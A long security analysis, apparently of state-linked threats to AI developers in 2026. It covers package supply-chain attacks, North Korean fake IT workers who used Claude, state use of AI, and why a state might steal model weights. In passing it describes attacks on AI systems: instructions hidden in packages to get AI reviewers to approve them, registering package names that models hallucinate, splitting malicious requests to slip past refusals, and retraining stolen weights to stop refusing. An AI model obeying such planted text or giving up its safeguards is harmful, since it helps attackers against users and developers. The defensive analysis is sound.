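Accounts of the attack's size and speed differ slightly. Microsoft and *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) both report more than 140 packages, and Snyk later added another to its list. Likhith puts the packages' combined downloads at over 1.1 million a week. Microsoft's timeline lists one time for the release of all the packages, while *Mastra npm Org Compromised* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the release took 27 minutes.

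The hackers seem to have wanted cryptocurrency. Their malware looked for 166 kinds of wallet in the victim's browsers, copied the browsing history and recorded details of the computer, such as its name and installed programs. Microsoft's list of what the malware collected does not include source code, AI models or keys to AI services. Victims still had to replace all their passwords and keys, because the malware could run any command the hackers sent.

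On some valuable Windows computers, the hackers also installed a second backdoor, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore an important system folder, and added a service that gave them full control each time the computer started.

Two days after the attack, Microsoft attributed it to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence. The servers and the hackers' behavior after breaking in matched Sapphire Sleet's earlier operations, and the group had used the second backdoor before.

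### Amazon's findings and the Rust packages

On July 29, 2026, Amazon linked the axios hackers to three earlier attacks, according to *Amazon uncovers broad North Korean hacking campaign against open-source software* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The first, in March 2025, involved a little-known npm package called typo-crypto. The other two, in September 2025, involved the very popular packages debug and chalk.

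AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* makes the link with medium confidence, based on similar code, methods and control servers. Amazon thinks typo-crypto was a test because few people downloaded it. The hackers poisoned debug and chalk by deceiving a trusted maintainer, as they later did with axios. The security company Wiz found that the two poisoned packages affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

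If Amazon is right, Sapphire Sleet had been practicing for a year before it attacked axios. Amazon sees a financial motive in all of these attacks. A hacker who poisons a few popular packages can reach thousands of organizations with much less work than breaking into each one separately.

The next attack moved from npm to the package registry for the programming language Rust. On August 20, 2026, somebody used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of three packages: arrayref, internment and append-only-vec. They stayed online for 86 to 107 minutes, according to *Supply chain attack on arrayref* (Goregaokar, 2026), written on behalf of Rust's security team. The team thinks hackers had compromised the maintainer's computer or login.

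*North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the Rust package arrayref had more than 245 million downloads. It had gone ten years without a dependency before the hackers added one whose name closely resembled that of a trusted Rust package.

Rust packages can contain a build script, which runs when a programmer builds a program from source code. The hackers hid their malware there, so building a project that used arrayref was enough to infect the computer. They also marked recent good versions as withdrawn. Programmers who saw the resulting warnings might have upgraded to the bad version to clear them.

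The evidence for North Korean involvement is good but indirect. Wiz's *Rust Supply Chain Attack on arrayref* reports that the malware contacted its server in the same distinctive way as the Mastra malware, and that one victim saw traffic to an address used in the axios attack. Wiz calls this a substantial overlap, a weaker claim than Microsoft made about Mastra. Wiz also corrected its first account, which said the malware had stolen browser passwords. The malware only listed which logins the browser had saved. News reports from the first day may still contain the error.

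The campaigns have continued. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) describes one from November that spread through projects on GitHub.

### How well do release delays work?

Waiting a day before installing new releases would probably have stopped all the 2026 package attacks described here. Axios, TanStack and the Rust packages were clean again within a day, and security companies were warning about Mastra on the day of the attack. The main installers for JavaScript packages now let users set a minimum release age, which Tenable's examples set to seven days. In late July GitHub added a three-day wait to Dependabot, its tool for fetching updates automatically.

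Scanners can find malware in new packages even if everybody waits to install them. Socket's scanner took about six minutes to flag the malware behind the axios attack, and Microsoft found the Mastra attack partly from the way the hackers had published it.

The TeamCity attacks showed that companies still have to install urgent fixes quickly, so a company's security team should be able to approve one early. Each exception should cover one named version, because a general exception for "security fixes" would also let in a malicious release described as a security fix.

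Delays are also less useful against patient attackers. Amazon has seen packages that stay harmless for weeks or months while their authors fix bugs and gain users. Others fetch instructions from a website that the attacker controls, so every installed copy can turn malicious on the same day without a new release. Some attackers split their malware among several packages, each of which looks harmless by itself.

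Turning off install scripts is a useful second defense, which Microsoft recommended after the Mastra attack. It would have stopped the malware in axios and Mastra from running automatically. Some legitimate packages need their scripts, so a company has to allow those individually. The setting would not have stopped typo-crypto, whose malware ran only when a program gave it a particular input. Because it is an npm setting, it also has no effect on Rust's build scripts.

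A company can also check that a new version came from the project's usual release system. This check would have caught the bad versions of axios and Mastra, but not those of TanStack, because the attackers had taken over TanStack's release system and, as ThreatLocker notes, the packages carried valid proof of origin.

AI coding agents add to the risk because they often install packages with little human review. An AI model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can register that name and wait for another person or agent to get the same recommendation. Amazon also expects attackers to hide instructions in packages to get AI reviewers to approve them. A minimum release age should therefore apply to agents as well as people, and agents should not be able to change it.

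### Were AI companies targets or bystanders?

OpenAI was almost certainly not the intended target of the axios attack. The hackers chose a package that a huge number of companies use, and nothing in their malware was specific to AI. OpenAI was also one of thousands of victims of the TanStack malware or related malware, but those attackers were not North Korean.

Mastra is the strongest case for deliberate targeting of AI developers, since only people who build AI agents have much use for it. But the malware looked for cryptocurrency wallets, and the hackers may have had no interest in AI research. They may have chosen Mastra because one forgotten account let them publish so many packages at once, or because they expected its users to own cryptocurrency.

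An AI company can still become a target after the infection. The Mastra malware sent back a list of installed programs, which helped the hackers identify valuable computers and install a second backdoor on them. They might have kept access to a computer at a frontier AI developer, or sold that access to someone who wanted model weights more than cryptocurrency. A developer that finds one of these packages on its network should look for later activity by the hackers, even if the infected machine had no cryptocurrency wallet.

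## How do North Korean operatives get hired at technology firms?

North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs under other people's names. They pay accomplices, many of them American, to appear in interviews and keep the employer's laptop in their own homes. Unlike the hackers who pose as recruiters, most of these workers do the job they were hired for, or pay somebody else to do it, and send the wages to their government.

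### One hire from start to finish

Nisos, a company that investigates job applicants and employees, has tracked one North Korean cell since mid-2025. According to its paper *People, Process, Personas*, the cell had 22 operatives between December 2024 and September 2025. Team leads and an administrator supervised the operatives, who each ran one to four false identities.

An operative first needs a real American to impersonate. The cell bought identity details and online accounts from brokers for $20 to $200 an item and checked that the Social Security numbers were valid. It then usually opened new email and LinkedIn accounts in the victims' names. A background check would find a real person, while the employer's messages went to the operative. The cell also obtained driver's licenses and altered the photos to match whoever would appear on camera. The operatives used their other false names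 to act as references for one another.

Some Americans knowingly lend their identities to North Korean IT workers. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) reports that the workers pay to use people's professional networking accounts, which often show years of genuine activity. The workers look for people who are short of money.

One North Korean cell used software to tailor each résumé to the job description. It sent at least 166,893 applications in about nine months, or roughly 28 a day for each operative. These led to more than 21,000 interviews and 76 job offers, or about one offer for every 2,200 applications (Lagonsin, 2026, *North Korea IT fraud cell flooded US firms with 167,000 bids*).

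In interviews, the operatives used AI tools that coached them on their answers. Sometimes an American accomplice, whom the cell called a "native", supported the false identity while an operative supplied the technical answers.

In an early public case in 2024, KnowBe4, a company that trains other companies' staff to recognize scams, hired a North Korean who was using a stolen American identity. KnowBe4 had interviewed the candidate four times by video, run a background check and confirmed that the person matched the photo on the application, according to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024). It later fired the employee. Its checks had mostly tested whether the parts of the identity agreed with one another, so a consistent false identity could pass them.

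After the offer, the new employee asks the company to send the work laptop to an accomplice's address. The accomplice runs a laptop farm, a house or office where company laptops stay switched on and connected for remote workers who are secretly abroad. The employer sees an American internet address and assumes the employee is in the United States.

Some operatives control the laptop with ordinary remote desktop software, which the employer's security tools can look for. Others have the accomplice attach a small device called a KVM (for "keyboard, video, mouse"), which sends the laptop's screen image over the internet and passes back the operative's typing. The laptop treats the device as a normal screen and keyboard, so there may be no suspicious program to find.

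Operatives don't always do the job themselves. Some members of the cell hired a third party to do it, and the FBI says North Korean workers increasingly pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. Three people could therefore be behind one employee account: the American the employer met on video, the North Korean who applied and the freelancer who writes the code.

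The wages go to an accomplice's bank account or a shell company, and then abroad. In March 2026, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned people who help move the money abroad (*Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*). One of them, the head of a Vietnamese company, had converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans over two years. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85–90 percent of what the workers earn.

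### The applicant who wanted to be an AI architect

In June 2025, a suspected North Korean operative applied to Nisos for a remote job as lead AI architect, and Nisos began investigating. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) says the applicant's list of skills almost certainly came from the job advertisement. Other résumés online under the same name listed two different universities and many different employers.

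The applicant claimed to live in Florida. During the video interview, Nisos asked about a nonexistent "hurricane George" that had supposedly hit the state within the past week. The applicant looked at another screen and began, "How can I say?", as they had with other questions they could not answer from a script. Nisos thought the applicant was waiting for a chatbot to respond.

Nisos worked with law enforcement to use the applicant, a North Korean operative, as an unwitting source for several months, according to the company's account after NBC News covered the case. The investigation exposed a laptop farm in Florida and then the wider network.

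The cell tried to avoid cybersecurity jobs, where colleagues might have exposed its operatives. The applicant to Nisos may not have noticed that the company investigates North Korean job fraud, since someone who sends out dozens of applications a day probably doesn't read much about each employer. An application for an AI job is also weak evidence of an interest in AI secrets when the applicant applies for so many jobs.

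### How operatives used Claude to do their jobs

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep jobs at technology companies. Work on the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61 percent of their activity, other programming 26 percent, interview preparation 10 percent and server software 3 percent. About 80 percent of their use was consistent with already having a job.

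The operatives used Claude to invent careers, adapt résumés and get live help during coding tests. Once hired, they had it explain code, fix errors and write messages to colleagues. Some needed help with very simple things. Anthropic's simulated examples of their questions include one about the meaning of a typed smiley face and one about a message that mentioned a picnic.

Anthropic concluded that these operatives could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without AI. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which probably limited how many it could send out. If AI can replace much of that training, the country can use more workers, and each can hold more jobs.

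The finding applies only to the people Anthropic caught, and a skilled programmer who rarely asked for help would have been harder to notice. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the United States and ten allies issued on July 31, says many of the workers have high-level technical skills. Heavy use of AI is a poor sign of fraud, since many honest programmers rely on the same tools.

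### How large is the scheme?

Published figures cover different things, and the most dramatic ones are usually for applications. The Asia Business Daily's *Employee at US IT Company Hacked on First Day of Remote Work* reports that an engineering manager at the startup Cinder suspected about 80 percent of applicants on some job sites were North Korean agents. That figure is one company's suspicion and doesn't show how many such applicants were hired.

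Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's security business, said that nearly every Fortune 500 company had unknowingly hired at least one North Korean, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms*. Carmakal is well placed to know because Mandiant investigates intrusions at many large companies, but outsiders can't check his claim because they have no list of the employers. Fortune (2025) reported that CrowdStrike was investigating about one case a day.

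The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes the largest of the three court cases below. Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona, with notes recording which company and false identity each computer belonged to. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops there, and she had sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. She had charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help, according to Fortune (2025).

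The second case led to prison sentences in April 2026 for two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. In the third, prosecutors announced charges against 14 people in October 2026, according to Otto's *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (2026). Those charges are still allegations.

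| Case | Employers | Revenue | People whose identities the workers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 309 in the United States and two abroad | More than $17 million | 68 |
| New Jersey | More than 100 | More than $5 million | At least 80 |
| October 2026 indictment | More than 70 | About $3 million | More than 25 |

These cases total about $25 million over several years. The US Treasury puts the scheme's revenue at nearly $800 million in 2024 alone, so prosecutors have brought only a small part of it to court. The Treasury did not explain its estimate, and Fortune gave a lower figure, up to $600 million a year. North Korea rejects such accusations. It said the July alert was meant to "tarnish the image" of the country, according to The Star's *North Korea condemns US and allies' cyber threat warning* (2026).

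Raids have changed the workers' methods but have not stopped them. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that US authorities searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. That is fewer than five devices per home, compared with Chapman's 90 laptops. The FBI says the workers now spread their laptops over more homes so that they lose less in each raid. CrowdStrike, which helped the investigators, expected the operation to have only a limited effect.

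Prosecutors have also pursued the people who supply identities. A Ukrainian broker received five years in prison for selling stolen identities that North Koreans used to get jobs at 40 American companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

### Why do the workers settle for wages?

The income from each employer is modest. In the Arizona case it averaged:

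$17 million ÷ 309 companies ≈ $55,000

A developer at an AI company may have access to things worth far more than $55,000. RAND's figure for the cost of training GPT-4 is $78 million, about 1,400 times as much. The comparison is rough, because most developers can't copy model weights and a thief couldn't sell them for what they cost to train. Still, a competitor might pay well over $55,000 for unpublished research or source code.

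One reason for operatives to prefer wages to theft is that a worker who does the job adequately may be paid for years, whereas a theft can end the job and lead investigators to the laptop farm. When one house holds 90 laptops, stealing from one employer could put the income from dozens of others at risk.

Wages are also easier to collect than money from stolen files, because an employer pays in dollars on a fixed date. A thief has to work out which files are valuable, find a buyer and negotiate without being caught. The workers' teams are organized to win jobs, and they can earn well even though most applications fail. If all 76 of the Nisos cell's offers had led to jobs that paid the Arizona average, the cell would have earned about $4.2 million, or $190,000 per operative.

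These reasons are inferred from how the teams work, but investigators agree that the main goal is to make money. Nisos found that the cell it investigated concentrated on earning money through employment. Okta, which provides login services to companies, says the scheme's primary aim is to raise funds and that US agencies have identified "several outlier cases" of espionage or extortion.

Even a worker who only wants wages can leak a lot of data. The FBI says the workers "almost always exfiltrate data", because most have to record their screens to document their daily work. A programmer's recordings could show source code, private messages and plans for new products. The worker records the screen on their own computer, so software on the company's laptop may not detect it. If North Korea's intelligence agencies became interested in an AI developer, they might already have months of recordings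 to study.

The operatives might also have help finding buyers. Amnokgang, a North Korean company named in the March sanctions, manages IT workers abroad and also obtains and sells military and commercial technology.

### Theft, extortion and threats

In the New Jersey case, a worker took data from a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, someone overseas used a company laptop to open technical files without permission. Some of the files were marked as subject to ITAR, the US rules that restrict exports of military technology.

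Other workers have allegedly stolen money directly. US prosecutors charged four North Koreans over the theft of more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two companies, HR Dive reported. The Treasury says some workers have also put malware on their employers' networks.

Extortion often starts when an employer discovers the fraud. Workers who have lost the job have no more wages to protect, but they can use the stolen data to get one last payment. The FBI has also seen workers threaten violence. According to Greig, some have paid Americans to go to victims' offices and intimidate them.

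A company should cut off a suspected worker's access before confronting them, and assume they have copied everything they could open. It also needs a lawyer, because the US can impose civil penalties even on companies that violate sanctions unknowingly. Employers in the New Jersey case lost at least $3 million to legal fees, network repairs and other damage, more than half of what the scheme earned.

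### Applications and hires at AI companies

Of these cases, the defense contractor's is the clearest example at a company that develops AI, because it involved both a hire and a theft. The Justice Department describes the stolen files as technical data and does not mention AI models. The Nisos case involved only a job application, to a company that doesn't build AI models. In the Arizona case, the workers got a job at a Silicon Valley technology company, but the IRS does not name the company or report a theft there.

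None of these cases identifies a frontier AI developer as an employer, but prosecutors usually leave employers unnamed, so this is weak evidence that no such developer hired these workers. The workers choose some of their targets deliberately. Those in the Arizona case saved job postings from companies they wanted to join, and Greig reports that workers now seek identities that would qualify for jobs requiring US security clearance.

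Working for a contractor may be an easier way into an AI developer than getting hired there directly. According to FBI guidance from July 2025, North Koreans commonly find employment through contract work. An AI developer might pay an outside company to build a website or an internal tool, which is the kind of work that most of the operatives using Claude did. The developer may never interview the programmer, so it should require the contractor to check identities as carefully as the developer checks those of its own hires.

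### What do hiring checks catch, and whom do they hurt?

The FBI warns that no single sign reliably identifies a North Korean worker, and that aggressive screening is unusually likely to harm honest people. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a company and 100 of them are fake. A screening tool catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest applicants:

Fake applicants flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90

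Honest applicants flagged: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

If the company rejected everyone flagged, it would turn away 495 honest people, about 85 percent of those flagged, and still miss ten fakes. A warning sign should therefore lead to another check instead of an automatic rejection.

Filters based on names are especially unfair. They can exclude qualified people with similar names, and they can further harm victims of identity theft, since an American whose identity a North Korean operative has used may also be looking for a job.

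Document checks catch crude forgeries. The FBI suggests using E-Verify, a government service that checks whether someone may work in the United States, and asking for several forms of identification. But a stolen identity can pass E-Verify because it belongs to a real person, who may well have the right to work. Requiring a US passport would make fraud harder, but it would exclude honest applicants who don't have one.

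Meeting a candidate in person is a stronger check because it stops an operative who is abroad and has no accomplice, and it defeats altered video. The July alert mentions in-person interviews as one way for online job platforms to verify identities. An employer can limit the cost by meeting only the people it is about to hire. Travel can still be difficult for candidates who have a disability or care for a relative, so the employer should pay for it or send someone to meet them near home.

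North Korean workers already pay Americans to take drug tests and give fingerprints for them, so an accomplice can also attend an in-person meeting in the worker's place. The company can compare the person it met with the person on later video calls. If the same American always appears and somebody else does the work, colleagues may notice only when they ask that person to explain recent code without preparation. A nervous but honest employee might also do badly at that, so managers should not rely on one conversation.

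Laptop delivery is another good time to check a new hire's identity. The Nisos cell regularly asked employers to send computers to an address other than the one on the application. Honest people do this too, perhaps because they have just moved or are staying with family. The employer can ask why, then have the new hire collect the laptop from an office and show identification. This would not catch an accomplice who uses their own name and address.

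Companies can search their laptops for unapproved remote desktop programs and KVM devices. Okta says employees may use such devices for harmless reasons, so a company that finds one should ask the employee about it. These searches will miss some devices. Otto reports that CrowdStrike found the workers have been disguising their equipment since May 2026, for example by making a screen-capture device identify itself as a webcam.

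Limiting new employees' access reduces what a fake worker can steal, though it doesn't identify one. It is also the fairest of these measures, because it applies to every new employee without rejecting anyone. But it slows honest employees at first, since they have to ask for access to code or data they need.

A fake worker may stay for years and do good work, so a probation period is not enough. An AI developer should base access on what a job requires, however long the person has worked there. It should check workers' identities again in person before giving them access to model weights or the systems that sign software. They should do that work on a separate computer that stays in the office, where a laptop farm can't host it.

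## Why attack an AI developer when models can be rented or downloaded?

Hackers and propagandists working for Russia, Iran and North Korea already use AI without breaking into the companies that make it. Some open ordinary accounts under false details. Others run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Breaking into a frontier developer is much harder, so a state would do it only to get something that these accounts and models don't provide.

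### How the three states get AI now

Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, but some Iranian users have got around the block with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. In September 2026, Anthropic described several Iranian groups. Two linked units, which it associated with paramilitary and domestic security agencies, used 16 accounts to build surveillance tools, including a browser add-on that was disguised as a prayer-times program and collected the identities of social media users. Another user gathered public information on US Navy ships and drew up recommendations for targeting them. A third developed malware with free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten of that user's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks.

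Propagandists have used ChatGPT in similar ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Iranian campaign used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian campaign set up a fake research center in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an earlier campaign in which Russian accounts promoted a self-described expert community in Israel that praised Russia's "sovereignty".

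Hackers use AI for routine work too. Iran's APT42 has used it to look up official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described malware that contained harmless AI-written code as camouflage, and linked it to suspected Russian hackers. One program needlessly checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Google also saw North Korea's APT45 send thousands of prompts to analyze known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. The Russian group GTG-20006 went further and ran much of a spying campaign through Claude.

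Hackers can also use stolen keys, which make their activity appear to come from the key's owner. Anthropic's examples involve criminals and a political activist, not hackers working for these three states. But the criminals sell keys through brokers, and a state could buy from those brokers as easily as anyone else.

### Kimsuky's local models

Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau, has set up AI models on its own servers. The South Korean security company Genians studied logs for months from computers that the group used to control its malware. It found traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs that can run open-weight models locally. Ollama had created the files it makes when it first starts, so somebody had probably run it.

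The advantage is secrecy, because the hackers can process documents without sending sensitive information to an outside AI service, as Deccan Chronicle's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026) notes. Kimsuky had also set up a feature that lets a model search a collection of documents before it answers. A group with thousands of stolen emails could use this to find the ones that mention a particular diplomat. The servers also held speech-recognition software, which could turn recorded calls into searchable text. Genians presents these uses as likely next steps and does not report seeing them in an attack.

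Genians found no sign that Kimsuky was training models. The hackers had saved Korean-language tutorials, and Genians thought they were still learning how to build existing AI into their tools.

The hackers also still used commercial services. One wrote a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it with Google and pasted the English into ChatGPT. A group with a good local model and strict secrecy rules would probably not have sent that question to an American company.

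### Has any of these states stolen a frontier model?

There is no public evidence that Russia, Iran or North Korea has stolen a frontier developer's weights. iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025* reports that Google did not observe any advanced state-backed groups directly attacking frontier models or generative AI products in that period. Google also saw companies and researchers trying to copy its models' abilities by asking the models large numbers of questions.

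Paganini's *Google* (2026) turned this into a stronger claim, that such groups "have not breached frontier models". Google can't know that, because it sees its own systems much better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's and could have missed a careful intruder in either place. In a report in May, Google called frontier models "highly resilient to direct compromise" and said that attackers were concentrating on the software that connects models to other systems. Google sells frontier models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though the public cases fit it.

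How much the silence tells us depends on how often a theft would become public. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that one of these states had stolen a frontier model, and that half of such thefts would be public by now. Hearing of none would lower the chance to:

(0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5 percent

If only one theft in ten became public, the chance would still be about 9 percent, and the silence would tell us almost nothing.

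The lack of a public case is reasonable evidence against an Iranian theft but much weaker evidence against a Russian one. An Iranian persona would probably boast about stealing a famous model. A North Korean thief who wanted money would have to approach a buyer or threaten the victim, and either could reveal the theft. Russia's SVR would have strong reason to say nothing, and the developer might not notice the theft because it would still have its own copy of the weights.

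### Why stolen weights might add little

Most of what these states are known to do with AI doesn't require the best model. An ordinary one can write a propaganda article or a fake login page. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The company also said that none of the hacking operations relied on a technique new to defenders. A hacker who gets in with a stolen password may have little use for a stronger model.

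Open-weight models are also only months behind the best closed ones. The US standards agency NIST (2026) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack against a corporate network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

That is a large gap, but someone running their own model can keep trying. If the attempts were independent and these success rates were accurate, Kimi K3 would need 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success, and the best closed model would need two:

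Kimi K3: 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

Best closed model: 1 − 0.3² = 0.91

Making twenty-two attempts carried little risk in a simulation with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a well-monitored network, an early failure might get the attacker thrown out. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given initial access. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so the true rates could be quite different.

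Some open-weight models may have gained part of their skill from the American models that a thief would want. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese labs of illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting a model's answers on a huge scale and training another model on them. It attributed the largest campaign, of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba. It said Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models, some of which can be run with Ollama. Anthropic did not attribute any of the distillation to Russia, Iran or North Korea, but these countries may benefit from it when they download a Chinese model.

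Stolen weights also lose their value quickly. If open-weight models are eight months behind the stolen one and the thief needs two months to get it working, the theft gives the thief a lead of about six months. After that, a free download is just as good, and the thief has to break in again to regain the lead.

### Why they might add a lot

A state that rents an American model lets an American company see its requests. Some of the Iranian propagandists named their employers, jobs and locations in conversations with Claude. Anthropic banned the Iranian accounts it found and passed information about the naval targeting to government authorities. Users can sometimes get around a ban within days, but the company has already seen what they revealed.

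A provider in a friendlier country may not be any safer. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. Some of these came from a technician working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defense ministry, and they exposed valid login details for a government database. The technician presumably thought only DeepSeek would see them.

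Running an open-weight model locally would have avoided this. Stolen weights offer the same secrecy, so a thief benefits mainly if the stolen model is more capable than open-weight ones.

| How a state gets the model | Who can see its requests | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Account or stolen key | The developer | Strong public models with safeguards |
| Open-weight download | Nobody outside | A model some months behind the best |
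| Stolen weights | Nobody outside | Possibly a model that no customer can use |

The difference is greatest for models that developers restrict or have not released. Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public. Fable is generally available but has stronger safeguards against hacking. When the Chinese lab Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, the safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu switched to other models. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the separate filters that check users' requests, and retrain it to stop refusing.

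Criminals already want access to unreleased models. A Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days while trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. It stole some customers' keys but failed to reach the model. Anthropic described the group as financially motivated, so the case is not evidence of a Russian government plan.

An intruder might also use an unreleased model through an employee's account, without copying it. This avoids a large data transfer, but the developer could still record the requests and close the account.

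Stealing weights for phishing or propaganda would be a poor use of a skilled hacking team. Theft makes more sense when the work is too secret to show a provider, or when a better model could find software flaws that nobody else knows about. Even a six-month lead could then be worth having, because a backdoor installed during those months might stay in place for years.

### Could a small state run a stolen model?

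Running a large model takes far less hardware than training one. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, and stores each in one byte:

1 trillion × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

A server with eight AI chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has:

8 × 141 gigabytes = 1,128 gigabytes, or about 1.13 terabytes

At one byte per parameter, the model fits on one server, with 128 gigabytes left for the text it is processing, but it would need two servers at two bytes per parameter. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but even one with five trillion parameters would need only about five servers at one byte per parameter.

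If an hour on each chip costs $2, one server running all year costs:

8 chips × $2 × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ $140,000

Using 100,000 chips for 90 days at the same price costs $432 million, about 3,000 times as much. North Korea's hackers steal enough money to pay for either, but training would also require skilled engineers, a great deal of electricity and 100,000 chips that the United States tries to keep from the country. Eight chips are much easier to smuggle, or an accomplice could rent them abroad. The Human Rights Foundation has highlighted a report that North Korea is making progress in AI despite the chip restrictions.

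A single server could support a small hacking team, but it could not provide a chatbot for a whole country or search thousands of programs for flaws at once. A state with more servers would therefore gain more from the same theft.

Getting the weights out is harder than running them. At 10 megabytes a second, copying a terabyte takes about 28 hours. At 100 kilobytes a second, the transfer would be less conspicuous, but it would take 116 days, and the thief would have to stay hidden while the model lost value.

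### Undisclosed flaws as a target

An AI developer may hold secrets that are smaller than its model weights and easier to use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

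The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update can't repair them. Organizations have to move to different methods, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Until others have done the same, a description of the weaknesses could be valuable to a spy, and it might be short enough for a hacker to copy from a researcher's mailbox in seconds.

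We can infer only a limited amount from the statement. It says the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers. It does not name the affected methods or say what an attacker could do with the weaknesses. A thief might find that an attack needed enormous computing power or did not work against anything useful.

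The findings also suggest a reason to steal a model's weights rather than rent access. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A paying customer should therefore find it hard to repeat the research, while someone with a stolen copy of an unreleased model could remove the safeguards and try.

Ordinary software flaws create a similar target. Google's AI agent Big Sleep looks for unknown flaws, and Google's CodeMender tool repairs them. Finding flaws is becoming easier for attackers too. Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude in automated work and found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. But a program's maintainers still have to check each report and release a fix, and then users have to install it.

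If an AI developer finds software flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, its list of unfixed flaws keeps growing. For example, if it reported 100 a month and maintainers fixed 60, the list would contain 480 after a year. A thief who copied the list could start exploiting those flaws the same day, without stealing a model or buying chips.

Developers can limit this danger by storing each report separately and deleting the technical details once the maintainers have them. They should also protect these reports as strongly as they protect weights. Controls designed to detect very large transfers will not detect the theft of a list, because the file is too small.

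### Which motives fit which state?

No public case shows any of these states attacking a frontier developer for the reasons below, so the table is inferred from their past operations and current needs.

| Motive | Best fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Russia | Its spies can stay hidden for months, and its own AI industry is short of chips |
| Money | North Korea | Its hackers and IT workers both raise funds for the government |
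| Customers' data | Russia and Iran | Russia spies on foreign officials, and Iran also hunts dissidents |
| Sabotage | Russia and Iran | Both have attacked companies that they associate with their enemies |
| Resale or barter | North Korea | It needs money and already trades weapons with Russia |
| Undisclosed flaws | Russia and North Korea | Russia intercepts communications, and North Korea is already using AI to study flaws |

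Of the three countries, Russia has the best use for a stolen copy of a frontier model. Its intelligence services could use it for work they would not want an American or Chinese company to see. Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centers have also made it harder for Russia to train a comparable model. Russia could still use an open-weight model for most purposes, so its motive for theft is strongest when a model is well ahead of anything it can download.

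Money is a simpler motive, and free models don't provide it. Kimsuky's search records were mainly about ways to earn foreign currency, and included a question about where to find Bitcoin users. A North Korean group inside an AI developer might look for cryptocurrency first, then threaten to publish whatever else it had found. A threat to publish model weights would be powerful, because anyone could then use the model.

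Customers' data would be useful to Iran's security agencies. The Iranian units that Anthropic caught were connected to a case-management system called Arman, which keeps a person's beliefs, social media accounts and criminal record in one file. One unit claimed to have investigated 6,388 Iranians in a year. Conversations with a chatbot could add a great deal to such a file. Russia would be more likely to look for the accounts of officials, soldiers and defense companies.

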